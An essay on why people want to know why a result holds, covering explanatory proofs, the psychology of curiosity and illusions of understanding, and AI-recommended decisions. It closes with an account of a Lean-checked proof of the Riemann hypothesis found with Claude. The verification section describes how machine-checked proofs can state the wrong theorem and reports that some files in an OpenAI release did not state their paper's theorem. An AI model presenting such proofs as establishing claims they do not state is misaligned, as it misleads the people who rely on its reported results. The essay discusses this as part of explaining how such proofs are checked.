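# Why people want to know why a result holds, and what that means for decisions recommended by AI

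## What does it mean to know why a result holds?

People who know that a result holds often also want to know why it holds, which is a different thing to know. A class can be right to believe a teacher who says that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and someone will still ask why. People ask this about many kinds of results. A result here means any conclusion that a person or a machine offers someone else to accept, such as a theorem, a forecast or a business plan. The reason a result holds is whatever makes it true, which may not be what convinces people of it. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but it does not cause the storm.

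Pure mathematics is a good place to study the difference between knowing that a result holds and knowing why, because a proof settles whether a theorem is true. If a mathematician accepts the proof but is still dissatisfied, doubt cannot be the reason, and we can ask what else is missing. Mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems that nobody questions, often because they want a better explanation.

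### Aristotle's distinction

The distinction goes back to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific knowledge from the fourth century BC. Aristotle held that people properly know a thing only when they know its cause and know that it could not be otherwise. His word for "cause", *aitia*, is broader than the English one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) notes that translators now tend to prefer "explanation". He also distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both kinds are logically sound, but only the second shows why the fact is true.

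Aristotle's example is that planets, unlike stars, do not twinkle. If nearby lights do not twinkle and distant ones do, we can infer from the planets' steady light that they are near. This argument is valid, but it doesn't explain why the planets are near. Their nearness explains their steady light, so an argument that starts from their nearness and concludes that they do not twinkle is an explanation. Two valid arguments can therefore use the same facts even though only one explains why its conclusion is true.

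Later readers applied this standard to mathematics. To prove that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, Euclid extends one side and reasons about the resulting exterior angle. Proclus, a philosopher of the fifth century AD, objected that the angles have this sum whether or not anyone extends a side, so the exterior angle can only be a sign of the fact and not its cause. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which Lange quotes in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (2016), makes a similar complaint about indirect proofs, which assume the opposite of a claim and derive a contradiction. It says that such proofs compel agreement without satisfying the understanding.

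### One theorem, two proofs

A simple theorem illustrates the difference. The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

One way to prove this is mathematical induction, which establishes a statement for every whole number from 1 up by showing that it holds for 1 and that, if it holds for some number n, it also holds for n + 1. This statement holds for 1 because 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers sum to n², adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1. That equals (n + 1)², so the statement also holds for n + 1.

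This proof leaves no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true. But D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, finds that the symbol manipulation gives no clue why sums of odd numbers should have anything to do with squares. The philosopher Mark Steiner (1999) pointed out a further limitation in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics: one usually has to discover a result before proving it by induction. Here, the formula n² has to be guessed before the proof can begin.

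The other proof represents numbers as arrangements of dots. Heath's *From Thales to Euclid* (1921), a history of Greek mathematics, describes how to turn any square of dots into the next larger square by adding a row around two of its sides. In the grid below, each digit stands for a dot, and equal digits belong to the same L-shaped border.

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Enlarging a square with n dots on each side to the next size takes n dots along one edge, n along the other and one for the corner, which makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to squares because each is the number of dots added to make the next square.

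A reader who has grasped this can solve problems that the induction alone does not prepare anyone for. For example, borders of 5, 7 and 9 dots enlarge a square of side 2 to a square of side 5, so 5 + 7 + 9 is 25 − 4, or 21. The same approach works for even numbers. If we start from a rectangle of one dot by two, the borders have 4, 6 and 8 dots, so the first n even numbers fill a rectangle of n by n + 1. Understanding, in the sense that matters here, means grasping why a result holds, and it shows in the ability to explain the result, apply it to new cases and say when it would fail.

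The contrast is less sharp than philosophers sometimes make it. The equation n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² describes the L-shaped border in symbols. Someone who reads 2n + 1 as two edges and a corner gets from the induction nearly everything the picture shows, and the picture proves the general theorem only to someone who notices that every border works the same way. Much of the difference depends on what a given reader can take from each proof.

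Philosophers disagree about whether proofs by induction explain their results. James Robert Brown thinks they typically do, because the passage from n to n + 1 best characterises the natural numbers. Marc Lange argued in 2009 that they do not, because an inductive proof could just as well begin at 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If both versions explained, he said, the case of 1 would help to explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. Alan Baker replied that the version starting from 5 is more of a patchwork and may explain less well, in which case there is no circle. D'Alessandro reports this reply with some sympathy, and it seems enough to block Lange's argument, though it does not show that Brown is right.

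### Three accounts of explanatory proof

Getting beyond such clashes of intuition requires a general account of what makes a proof explanatory. Steiner offered the most influential one in 1978. On his view, an explanatory proof relies on a "characterising property", which distinguishes an object from others in its family. The reader must also be able to see that the result depends on this property, so that replacing the object with another member of the family makes the theorem either fail or change in a way the reader can follow.

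One example is his proof that √2 is not a fraction, which *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) retells. If √2 were equal to a/b, with a and b whole numbers, then a² would equal 2b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in the prime factorization of a square, so a² contains an even number of 2s, while 2b² contains an odd number, and the two cannot be equal. The argument fails if the 2 under the root is replaced with 4, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. It works again for √3, this time by counting 3s.

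Lange gives a good counterexample to Steiner's account. The theorem that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6 can be proved by induction, and an induction of the same form proves that the product of any four is divisible by 24. The inductive proof therefore varies in just the way Steiner requires, but it leaves out the plain reason the first theorem holds, which is that among any three consecutive numbers at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3.

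Philip Kitcher proposed in a 1989 essay that to explain is to unify, so whether a proof explains depends on how it fits with other arguments. There are many ways to organise the statements a community of inquirers accepts into arguments that derive some from others. The best way derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, provided the patterns are strict enough to rule things out. A proof explains if it follows one of the patterns in that best collection.

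One of Kitcher's cases comes from algebra. By the end of the eighteenth century, mathematicians could solve equations up to the fourth degree, using a different substitution trick for the cubic and the quartic. Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought that these tricks worked but did not show why such solutions exist. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois found a single criterion for when an equation has a solution of this kind, which brought the four cases under one theory.

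However, crude methods can also unify. Using coordinates, one can turn a great many theorems of geometry into algebra and prove them by routine calculation. A method that proves so many theorems has a strong case for inclusion in Kitcher's collection. But as Lange objects, a coordinate proof about a symmetrical figure never shows that the symmetry is responsible for the result, so it explains little.

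Lange's own account begins with whatever strikes people about a result. Typing the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but only makes it more curious. A different proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number then equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. It seemed remarkable that all sixteen numbers had a property in common, and this proof traces that property to another one they share. For Lange, a proof explains a result when it uses the same kind of feature in the set-up of the problem as the one that stands out in the result. The feature may be a symmetry, a shared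 property or a surprising simplicity.

He accepts the consequence that when nothing about a result stands out, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. D'Alessandro doubts this, because some facts look accidental until someone sees the deep reason behind them. In those cases, people find the explanation before they think to ask for one.

### Do mathematicians agree about which proofs explain?

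All of these accounts rely on judgements that some proofs explain and others do not. For a long time, those judgements came mostly from the philosophers themselves or from mathematicians they chose to quote. If mathematicians in general disagreed about which proofs explain, there might be nothing stable for a theory to describe.

Early evidence pointed that way. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate how well each of twenty adjectives described the same proof, and found no sign of strong agreement. But "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives, and it is hard to rate a single proof without another to compare it with.

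Mejía Ramos and colleagues used comparisons instead. They took nine arguments for the proposition that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed random pairs of these arguments to 38 research mathematicians, 16 in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers, and asked which argument in each pair better explained why the proposition holds. Each mathematician made 20 choices, for a total of 760. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that assigns each argument a score. In the model, the difference between two arguments' scores determines the odds that a mathematician prefers one to the other.

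| Argument | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges the equation and factorises it, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Puts y + 1 for x and solves for y | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that for any other x the two sides differ | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same argument as Elementary, in smaller steps | −0.18 |
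| Taylor series | Finds the roots from a series expansion | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Has a computer find roots very close to 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers split the judges into random halves and scored the arguments separately from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.947 on average. The Auckland and Rutgers scores correlated at 0.909. The result also counts somewhat against Lange, since the proposition is a very unremarkable piece of algebra and the judges still had no trouble ranking explanations of it.

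Other results fit poorly with philosophers' favourite examples. The visual argument came second to last, so a picture does not explain just by being a picture, whether or not the picture of dots explains its result. The proof by contradiction did rather well, although a tradition from Proclus through the *Port-Royal Logic* holds that such proofs do not explain. There was only one example of each type, and none of the nine was a proof by induction, so these results are hints at most.

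The most telling gap is between Elementary and Two-column. They make the same mathematical argument, and the instructions told the judges to ignore how an audience might receive it, but the scores imply that a judge would prefer the prose version about 85 times in 100. Mathematicians seem to respond partly to how easily they can take in an argument. That fits a newer family of theories, which hold that a proof explains when it produces the right sort of understanding in someone. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who co-wrote the study, defend one version, and D'Alessandro and Lehet's *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* defends another.

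It is unclear how much the agreement proves, because every judge had known this sort of algebra since school. Mejía Ramos and colleagues note that these newer theories predict less agreement over harder or more specialised proofs. They also did not test whether people who read the top-ranked argument could use it afterwards. The scores record which arguments experts judge to be explanatory, and an argument can seem explanatory without making its reader better able to handle a new case.

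### Verification and justification

Machines can now apply the standard of correctness for proofs. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, writes that a formal system of reasoning needs symbols, rules of grammar for combining them, axioms assumed without proof, and rules of deduction. There must also be a way to decide in a finite time whether a purported proof is correct, and a computer can then carry out that check.

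Formal verification is proof of this kind, in which a computer checks that a precisely stated claim follows from precisely stated assumptions. The program that does the checking is called a proof assistant. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, requires every step of the proof to be written in its own language.

Either way, somebody has to state exactly what the proof must establish. This statement is called the specification, and for the theorem about odd numbers it takes one line. Plans can have specifications too. For example, a delivery firm might require that every parcel arrive within two days and that no driver work more than nine hours. A program can test whether a schedule meets those conditions, but the test doesn't show whether they are the conditions the firm ought to care about.

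Most conclusions in ordinary life come with something looser than a proof. A justification is whatever someone offers in support of a result. It is checkable if it consists of stated claims that the recipient, or someone the recipient can rely on, can test without too much effort or expense, and if the test would show when a claim is wrong. For example, anyone with the sales figures can check the claim that sales fell in all six towns where a competitor opened last year.

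A plausible justification fits what the recipient already believes and sounds right, whether or not anyone could test it. "Customers today expect a seamless experience" is plausible, but it is hard to say what would count against it. Many good justifications are both plausible and checkable, but those that are only plausible are worrying because they can feel just as satisfying.

Checking a result is also different from explaining it. The sixteen divisions by 37 are easy to check, but they don't show why the result holds.

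### Three questions in one "why?"

Suppose an AI system advises a furniture retailer to close its four smallest shops, and the manager asks why. In mathematics "why" usually has one meaning, but here it has at least three, and a good answer to the question in one sense may not answer it in the others.

The manager may want to know why the recommendation is right, that is, which facts about the shops, the rents and the customers make closing the shops the better course. This is Aristotle's question applied to a business. A good answer would let the manager work out what would change if rents fell, much as the dots let a reader work out 5 + 7 + 9.

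Or the manager may want to know why the AI gave its answer. This is a question about a computer program, and the true answer may have little to do with furniture. Perhaps the system had processed many reports in which falling sales led to closures, and followed the pattern. An explanation of the answer is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), an essay on research into the inner workings of neural networks, requires the steps of a faithful explanation to correspond to the steps inside the model. An explanation that only predicts the same outputs doesn't qualify. By that measure, a sound analysis of the rents could be unfaithful if the model never used it.

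The manager may also be asking why anyone should act on the advice. Lange distinguishes explaining why a theorem holds from explaining why we should believe it, and the two differ even more for advice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives predictions without explanations to an oracle. Grounds for believing an oracle must come from outside the prediction, for instance from a record of how often its past recommendations turned out right. Such grounds can be strong even when the reason why the prediction holds is unknown. Even a manager who believes the advice has to weigh what the closures would cost if it were wrong, whether the company could reopen the shops later, and whether the AI was optimizing for the company's actual aims or only the ones somebody typed in.

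A fluent paragraph about rents and footfall can seem to answer all of these questions. The manager can check the claims about rents against the leases, but the leases contain no evidence of how the AI reached its recommendation.

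## Why do people want the reason when they already have the answer?

In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates describes a traveller who has the right opinion about which road goes to the town of Larissa but has never been there and doesn't really know. He says this traveller will arrive just as well as someone who knows the way, and will guide others just as well. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than a true opinion.

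Socrates replies that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, a sculptor who in legend made figures that could move. Such a statue is worth a great deal if it is tied in place, because otherwise it will escape. True opinions do good while they stay, but they tend to slip away until someone ties them down with what W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation calls "causal reasoning". The Greek phrase contains *aitia*, the word Aristotle later used in his account of knowledge.

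The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a practical reading of this. If the road to Larissa at first seems to lead in the wrong direction, a traveller with only an opinion might lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows, say, that the road has to go around a marsh will keep walking.

Keeping an opinion in place can't be the whole value of a reason, though, because stubbornness does that too. Reasons also hold false opinions in place. The psychologists Williams and Lombrozo (2010) cite a 1991 review by Derek Koehler, which covers evidence that explaining why a hypothesis is true makes people believe it more. A traveller on the wrong road who thinks it is going around a marsh would be harder to turn around. But a good reason, unlike stubbornness, also gives the traveller something to check. A road that goes around a marsh should bend back on the other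 side, and if it doesn't, the traveller has grounds to stop.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski raises a different difficulty by pointing out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. If beliefs are like coffee, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source. That is a fair point about one cup, but people who will want coffee again tomorrow have reason to care whether the machine is reliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Plato's own answer relies on practical benefits of this kind. Even after the comparison with the statues, Socrates maintains that true opinion is as useful as knowledge for getting things done. He is right about a single trip in ordinary conditions, but a reason becomes useful when conditions change, something goes wrong or somebody asks for it.

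### What a reason is good for

Knowing why a result holds can help people apply it to new cases. In November 1693 the diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two sixes from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Pepys favoured the eighteen dice. Stigler (2006) recounts in *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* that Newton correctly calculated the chances as 0.665 for six dice and 0.619 for twelve, and said that the chance for eighteen was lower still (it is 0.597).

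Newton also gave Pepys a reason. The player with six dice wins with any six that comes up, whereas the player with twelve gets nothing for a single six. This reason is flawed, although it sounds right. It doesn't depend on how often a die shows a six, so it should also hold for weighted dice. But if each die shows a six a quarter of the time, the chance of winning is 0.822 with six dice and 0.842 with twelve, so anyone who relied on Newton's reason to bet on weighted dice could back the wrong player.

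The real reason, which explains both tables, is how the number of sixes each player needs compares with the average. Six fair dice show one six on average, twelve show two and eighteen show three, so each player needs the average number. The chance of getting at least the average is always somewhat over a half. The excess depends on the chance of getting exactly the average, which falls as the number of dice grows. Six of the weighted dice average 1.5 sixes and twelve average 3, so both players need fewer than the average, and throwing more dice makes a large shortfall less likely.

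Knowing the reason for a result can also help people notice when the result no longer holds. Suppose a bakery bakes forty extra loaves every Thursday and always sells them. An owner who knows that the customers come from a street market will stop baking them as soon as the market moves to Saturday, while one who knows only that Thursdays are busy will keep baking them until they go unsold.

Reasons help people find errors by breaking an answer into claims they can test separately. If a builder says only that it is safe to knock down a kitchen wall, the owners can do little except trust the builder or find another one. If the builder adds that the wall carries no weight because the floor joists above run parallel to it, they can lift a floorboard and check. But a bad reason does not prove that the answer is wrong. Newton's argument was flawed, but his answer was correct because he had also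 counted the cases.

Knowing that something is true without knowing why can lead people to intervene in harmful ways. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, retell an example from Simon Newcomb, who noted in 1886 that fever was more common where people took more quinine, a treatment for malaria. A merchant could safely use quinine sales to forecast fever, but a governor who banned quinine to reduce fever would leave the sick without their medicine. People took quinine because of the fever, and only someone who knows this can tell whether to act on the quinine or the fever.

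Finally, people need reasons because they have to justify their decisions to each other. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription will probably have to tell the customer why. If the pharmacist says only that the system flagged it, the customer has nothing specific to respond to. If the pharmacist explains that the new drug can cause bleeding when taken with one the customer already takes, the customer can reply that a doctor stopped the other drug last week. A reason gives the person affected a way to correct the decision, which is part of why some officials have a legal duty to give one.

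But a reason can influence other people even if it is false. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), mention research on the social side of explaining, in which people may give explanations to shift blame, persuade, impress, or make themselves feel better. Someone who bets on a false reason about dice loses money sooner or later, but a false reason given to a customer at the pharmacy counter may have no effect except that the customer leaves.

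People also want reasons that they will never use. Very few of those who enjoy learning why the calculator's numbers are all divisible by 37 plan to use the fact. According to *Piquing Curiosity*, a paper on curiosity and déjà vu, researchers have long puzzled over why people enjoy inessential information, since curiosity presumably evolved to help them survive. A taste for reasons could be useful on the whole and still feel like an end in itself. Hunger exists because bodies need food, but people eat because they are hungry, usually without thinking about nutrition. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026), people were no less curious about an answer when they expected it to take more effort to get. This fits the explanation, because someone weighing effort against benefit should have been less curious.

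### What makes people ask

Liquin and Lombrozo note that people rarely wonder why a particular tree is 57 feet tall or why dogs have eyes. To find out what does make people ask why, they took forty "why" questions from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. The people asking these questions already accept the fact and want only the reason, so each question is a small version of Meno's puzzle.

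The three studies had 867 participants in total. In the first, 195 adults each rated eight of the questions on how curious they were about them and on thirteen other scales. The scales about what a person already believed, such as whether the fact was new or surprising, accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity. Adding the scales about what an answer would bring raised the figure to 51%. The best predictors were whether people expected the answer to teach them something new, whether they thought there was anything to learn from it, and whether they expected it to be useful to them later.

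The participants could then choose three of their eight questions and read the answers. The same ratings predicted these choices much less well, accounting for 5% of the variation without the forward-looking scales and 9% with them. With the other ratings held constant, participants were still more likely to choose a question if they expected to learn something from the answer, but expected usefulness made no clear difference. The evidence is only correlational, and someone who likes a question may give it high marks on every scale.

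A separate 2020 experiment by Liquin and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They used a task that let them calculate, with a statistical model, how much the possible answers to a "why" question would reduce a person's uncertainty. People were more curious when the calculated reduction was larger. To that extent, curiosity tracks how much people can actually learn, not just how much they expect to learn.

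### What explaining does to the person who explains

If reasons help people apply results to new cases, looking for reasons should make them better at handling those cases. Williams and Lombrozo tested this with pictures of eight imaginary robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Body shape was a fairly good guide to which was which, since three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones. Feet were a perfect guide, since all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' were flat, but this pattern was harder to spot because every robot's feet had a different shape.

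Of 150 participants, half had to explain why each robot might belong to its type and half had to describe it. Both groups had 50 seconds per robot. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Most of the describers who found any rule had settled for body shape. The explainers were also better at sorting new robots with foot shapes they had never seen.

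The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so attention does not account for the difference. But the describers tended to write down the particular shape, while the explainers more often used general terms that could cover several robots, such as "pointy". The describers were also better at recognising most of the robots they had studied. About two thirds of the explainers never found the rule, even though they had been asked for a reason.

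The same habit does harm when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to learn to sort ten vehicles into two types. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone could succeed by memorising the colours. The types also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones. The pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke it.

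Some participants explained each vehicle's type out loud, while others just thought aloud. They had up to fifteen rounds to sort all ten vehicles correctly. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never did so, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, and explaining again led to more mistakes when the patterns were imperfect. The explainers kept looking for a general rule when they would have done better to remember the individual cases. A manager who asks why each of ten shops did well may likewise settle on one rule that fits only eight of them.

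### When the question stops too early

People stop asking why when they feel that they understand, which can be long before they actually do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this "illusion of explanatory depth". According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same illusion, Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing out, step by step, how four of these work, they gave themselves lower ratings.

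People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots or of procedures such as cooking pasta, so the difficulty of the writing task alone does not seem to explain why they became more modest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse being able to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. When people say they understand a zip, for example, they may be noticing only that they can use one. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also makes people realise that they understand unrelated things less well than they thought.

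A correct answer can keep even experts from challenging a bad argument. Historians and statisticians discussed Newton's letters to Pepys many times from the late 1950s onwards, but Stigler found nobody who had pointed out that Newton's argument about the dice was wrong. He suspects that some readers skimmed it, some found the old-fashioned language unclear and trusted Newton, and some noticed a problem but didn't like to accuse him of a mistake when his numbers were right.

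Shiffrin and colleagues, including Stigler and Keil, think this is common in science. They argue that a plausible account of a cause too often ends the search for a better one. One of their examples is the mistaken idea that it should be easy to fire nuclear waste into the Sun because the Sun's gravity is so strong. Sending the waste out of the solar system is far easier, because a rocket leaving the Earth shares the Earth's speed around the Sun and has to lose nearly all of that speed before it can fall in.

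*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the classic study of whether a reason with no content can be enough. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

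| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than no reason when the favour was large. The groups were also small, with fifteen people in each, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. And people can let someone use a photocopier without believing that the person has explained anything.

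Langer's photocopier experiment is famous, but it is weak support for the idea that people accept any reason that follows "because". A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, reports 1,514 citations of the experiment, many of them quite uncritical. The post also cites *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), in which Folkes describes three more studies at copying machines. People were less willing to give way to someone who simply didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. When Folkes used Langer's original requests, she did not get Langer's result. Even young children ask again when an answer fails to explain, according to *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* (2023).

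Irrelevant content is more dangerous than no content because it can be mistaken for a reason. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included an irrelevant remark about the brain. Ordinary readers and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark, but neuroscience experts did not.

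A feeling of insight can also make people more likely to believe a claim that the insight doesn't support. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled. People who solved the anagram rated the statement as more likely to be true, even when it was false, and the effect was strongest for those who reported an "aha" moment.

The most direct evidence about explanations themselves comes from experiments that Liquin and Lombrozo reported in 2022. Participants took a fake test that supposedly identified which explanations they would learn most from. The researchers then labeled explanations "high" or "low" at random. Participants thought they had learned more from the ones labeled "high" and found them more satisfying. Their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to their scores on a test of what they had actually learned.

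The philosopher J. D. Trout had argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is true. He traced much of it to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. The later experiments mostly support him, but Laukkonen and colleagues found in 2021 that when people solve puzzles themselves, "aha" moments tend to go with correct solutions. A puzzle solver can usually check whether a solution works, while someone reading another person's account of why sales fell often can't check that account.

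Shiffrin and colleagues suspect that people feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may think a shallow explanation from such a source is a deep one. They expect these illusions to grow as answers become easier to obtain. This is a prediction based on older research, not a measurement, but a system that produces fluent explanations on request does give people the kind of answer that stops them from looking further.

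The wish for a reason is therefore a better guide than the satisfaction of having one. Curiosity rises where there is more to learn, and the reasons people look for help with new cases, errors and interventions. But people can feel satisfied because of a label, an irrelevant detail or the ease of operating a zip. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026), a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, accepts that explanations are always incomplete and recommends treating them as provisional and testing them, for instance by registering predictions before collecting the data. The furniture retailer's manager can do something similar with the advice to close four shops. If the reason is high rents and falling footfall, the manager can use it to predict which of the remaining shops are in trouble, and write down that list before opening their accounts.

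## What does a machine-checked proof leave out?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The problem dated from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, about 17 million lines, without a paper. By the next day other people had confirmed the proof was correct. Mathematicians then knew the hypothesis was true, but hardly anyone could begin to explain why.

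The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann wrote about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that everywhere else it is zero, the real part is exactly ½. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version, which extends much the same claim to a family of related functions.

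### The four checks

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported four checks in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the main public library of mathematics written in Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks follow four questions about AI-written Lean proofs in general that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days earlier.

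The first check was whether the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, which experts in Lean and in number theory had reviewed carefully. Of the four checks, only this one depends on people reading mathematics and judging what it means.

Next, dozens of people compiled the code by having Lean process every file on their own machines. It ran without errors and gave everyone the same raw proof, so the result did not depend on Alpöge's own computer. But compiling does not show what the code proves, since a library that proves only that 1 + 1 = 2 will also compile.

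The third check tested whether the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem can be named "Riemann hypothesis" but be a much easier statement, for instance because the author has changed the definition of the zeta function. The community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library. Both found that the two were identical.

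The last step was to check that the proof itself was valid. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, might have a bug that lets an invalid proof through. So the community also ran the raw proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers are mathematically guaranteed never to accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

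*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the 17 million lines contain no hidden assumption of what they are supposed to prove. An independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on and found no errors. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Williams (2026) concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had failed. That is right about the steps of the proof, but no program could have done the first check.

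### What only people can check

A program can compare two formal statements with each other, but not with what people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. Most readers would call this statement false because they would take the minus sign in its usual sense.

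The Riemann hypothesis has a small problem of the same kind. The zeta function goes to infinity at 1, so it has no value there. But every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one at 1 too. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is, in effect, that if zeta is zero at some number other than 1, −2, −4, −6 and so on, then that number's real part is ½. Leaving out 1 does no harm, because the function Riemann meant is not zero there, but a reader has to know which function he meant to judge this. The reader then has to check how Mathlib defines the zeta function, and the definitions that one relies on.

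People were in a good position to do this for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a line or two long, mathematicians have long agreed on what it means, and it was in Mathlib before there was a proof that someone might have wanted to tailor it to. Other AI-written proofs have had less attention. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October 2026 release did not state their paper's theorem. That figure comes from a news site and needs better support. But Torres also notes that, by Buzzard's account in mid-November, nobody had yet run the last two of the four tests on many of OpenAI's results. Matching a statement to what people want is even harder outside mathematics, where few goals can be stated in one line.

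### A theorem without a reason

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said after the Riemann proof had passed its checks. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) cites a 24 November report in The Register, a technology news site, as the source of the remark.

The description was fair, although Alpöge had roughly outlined the strategy. He says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a fact from school algebra, that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, even when each root is counted as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a root repeated 20 times at every point of some set, then the set has at most five points. A well-chosen polynomial can therefore put an upper limit on the size of a set that nobody can count directly.

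The usual way to tell whether a root repeats is to differentiate, and nobody has a good way to differentiate whole numbers. Claude suggested linking a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, so that each lift corresponds to one repetition. This gives some idea of the proof, but Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and that in places he was paraphrasing a summary by Claude that might make no sense.

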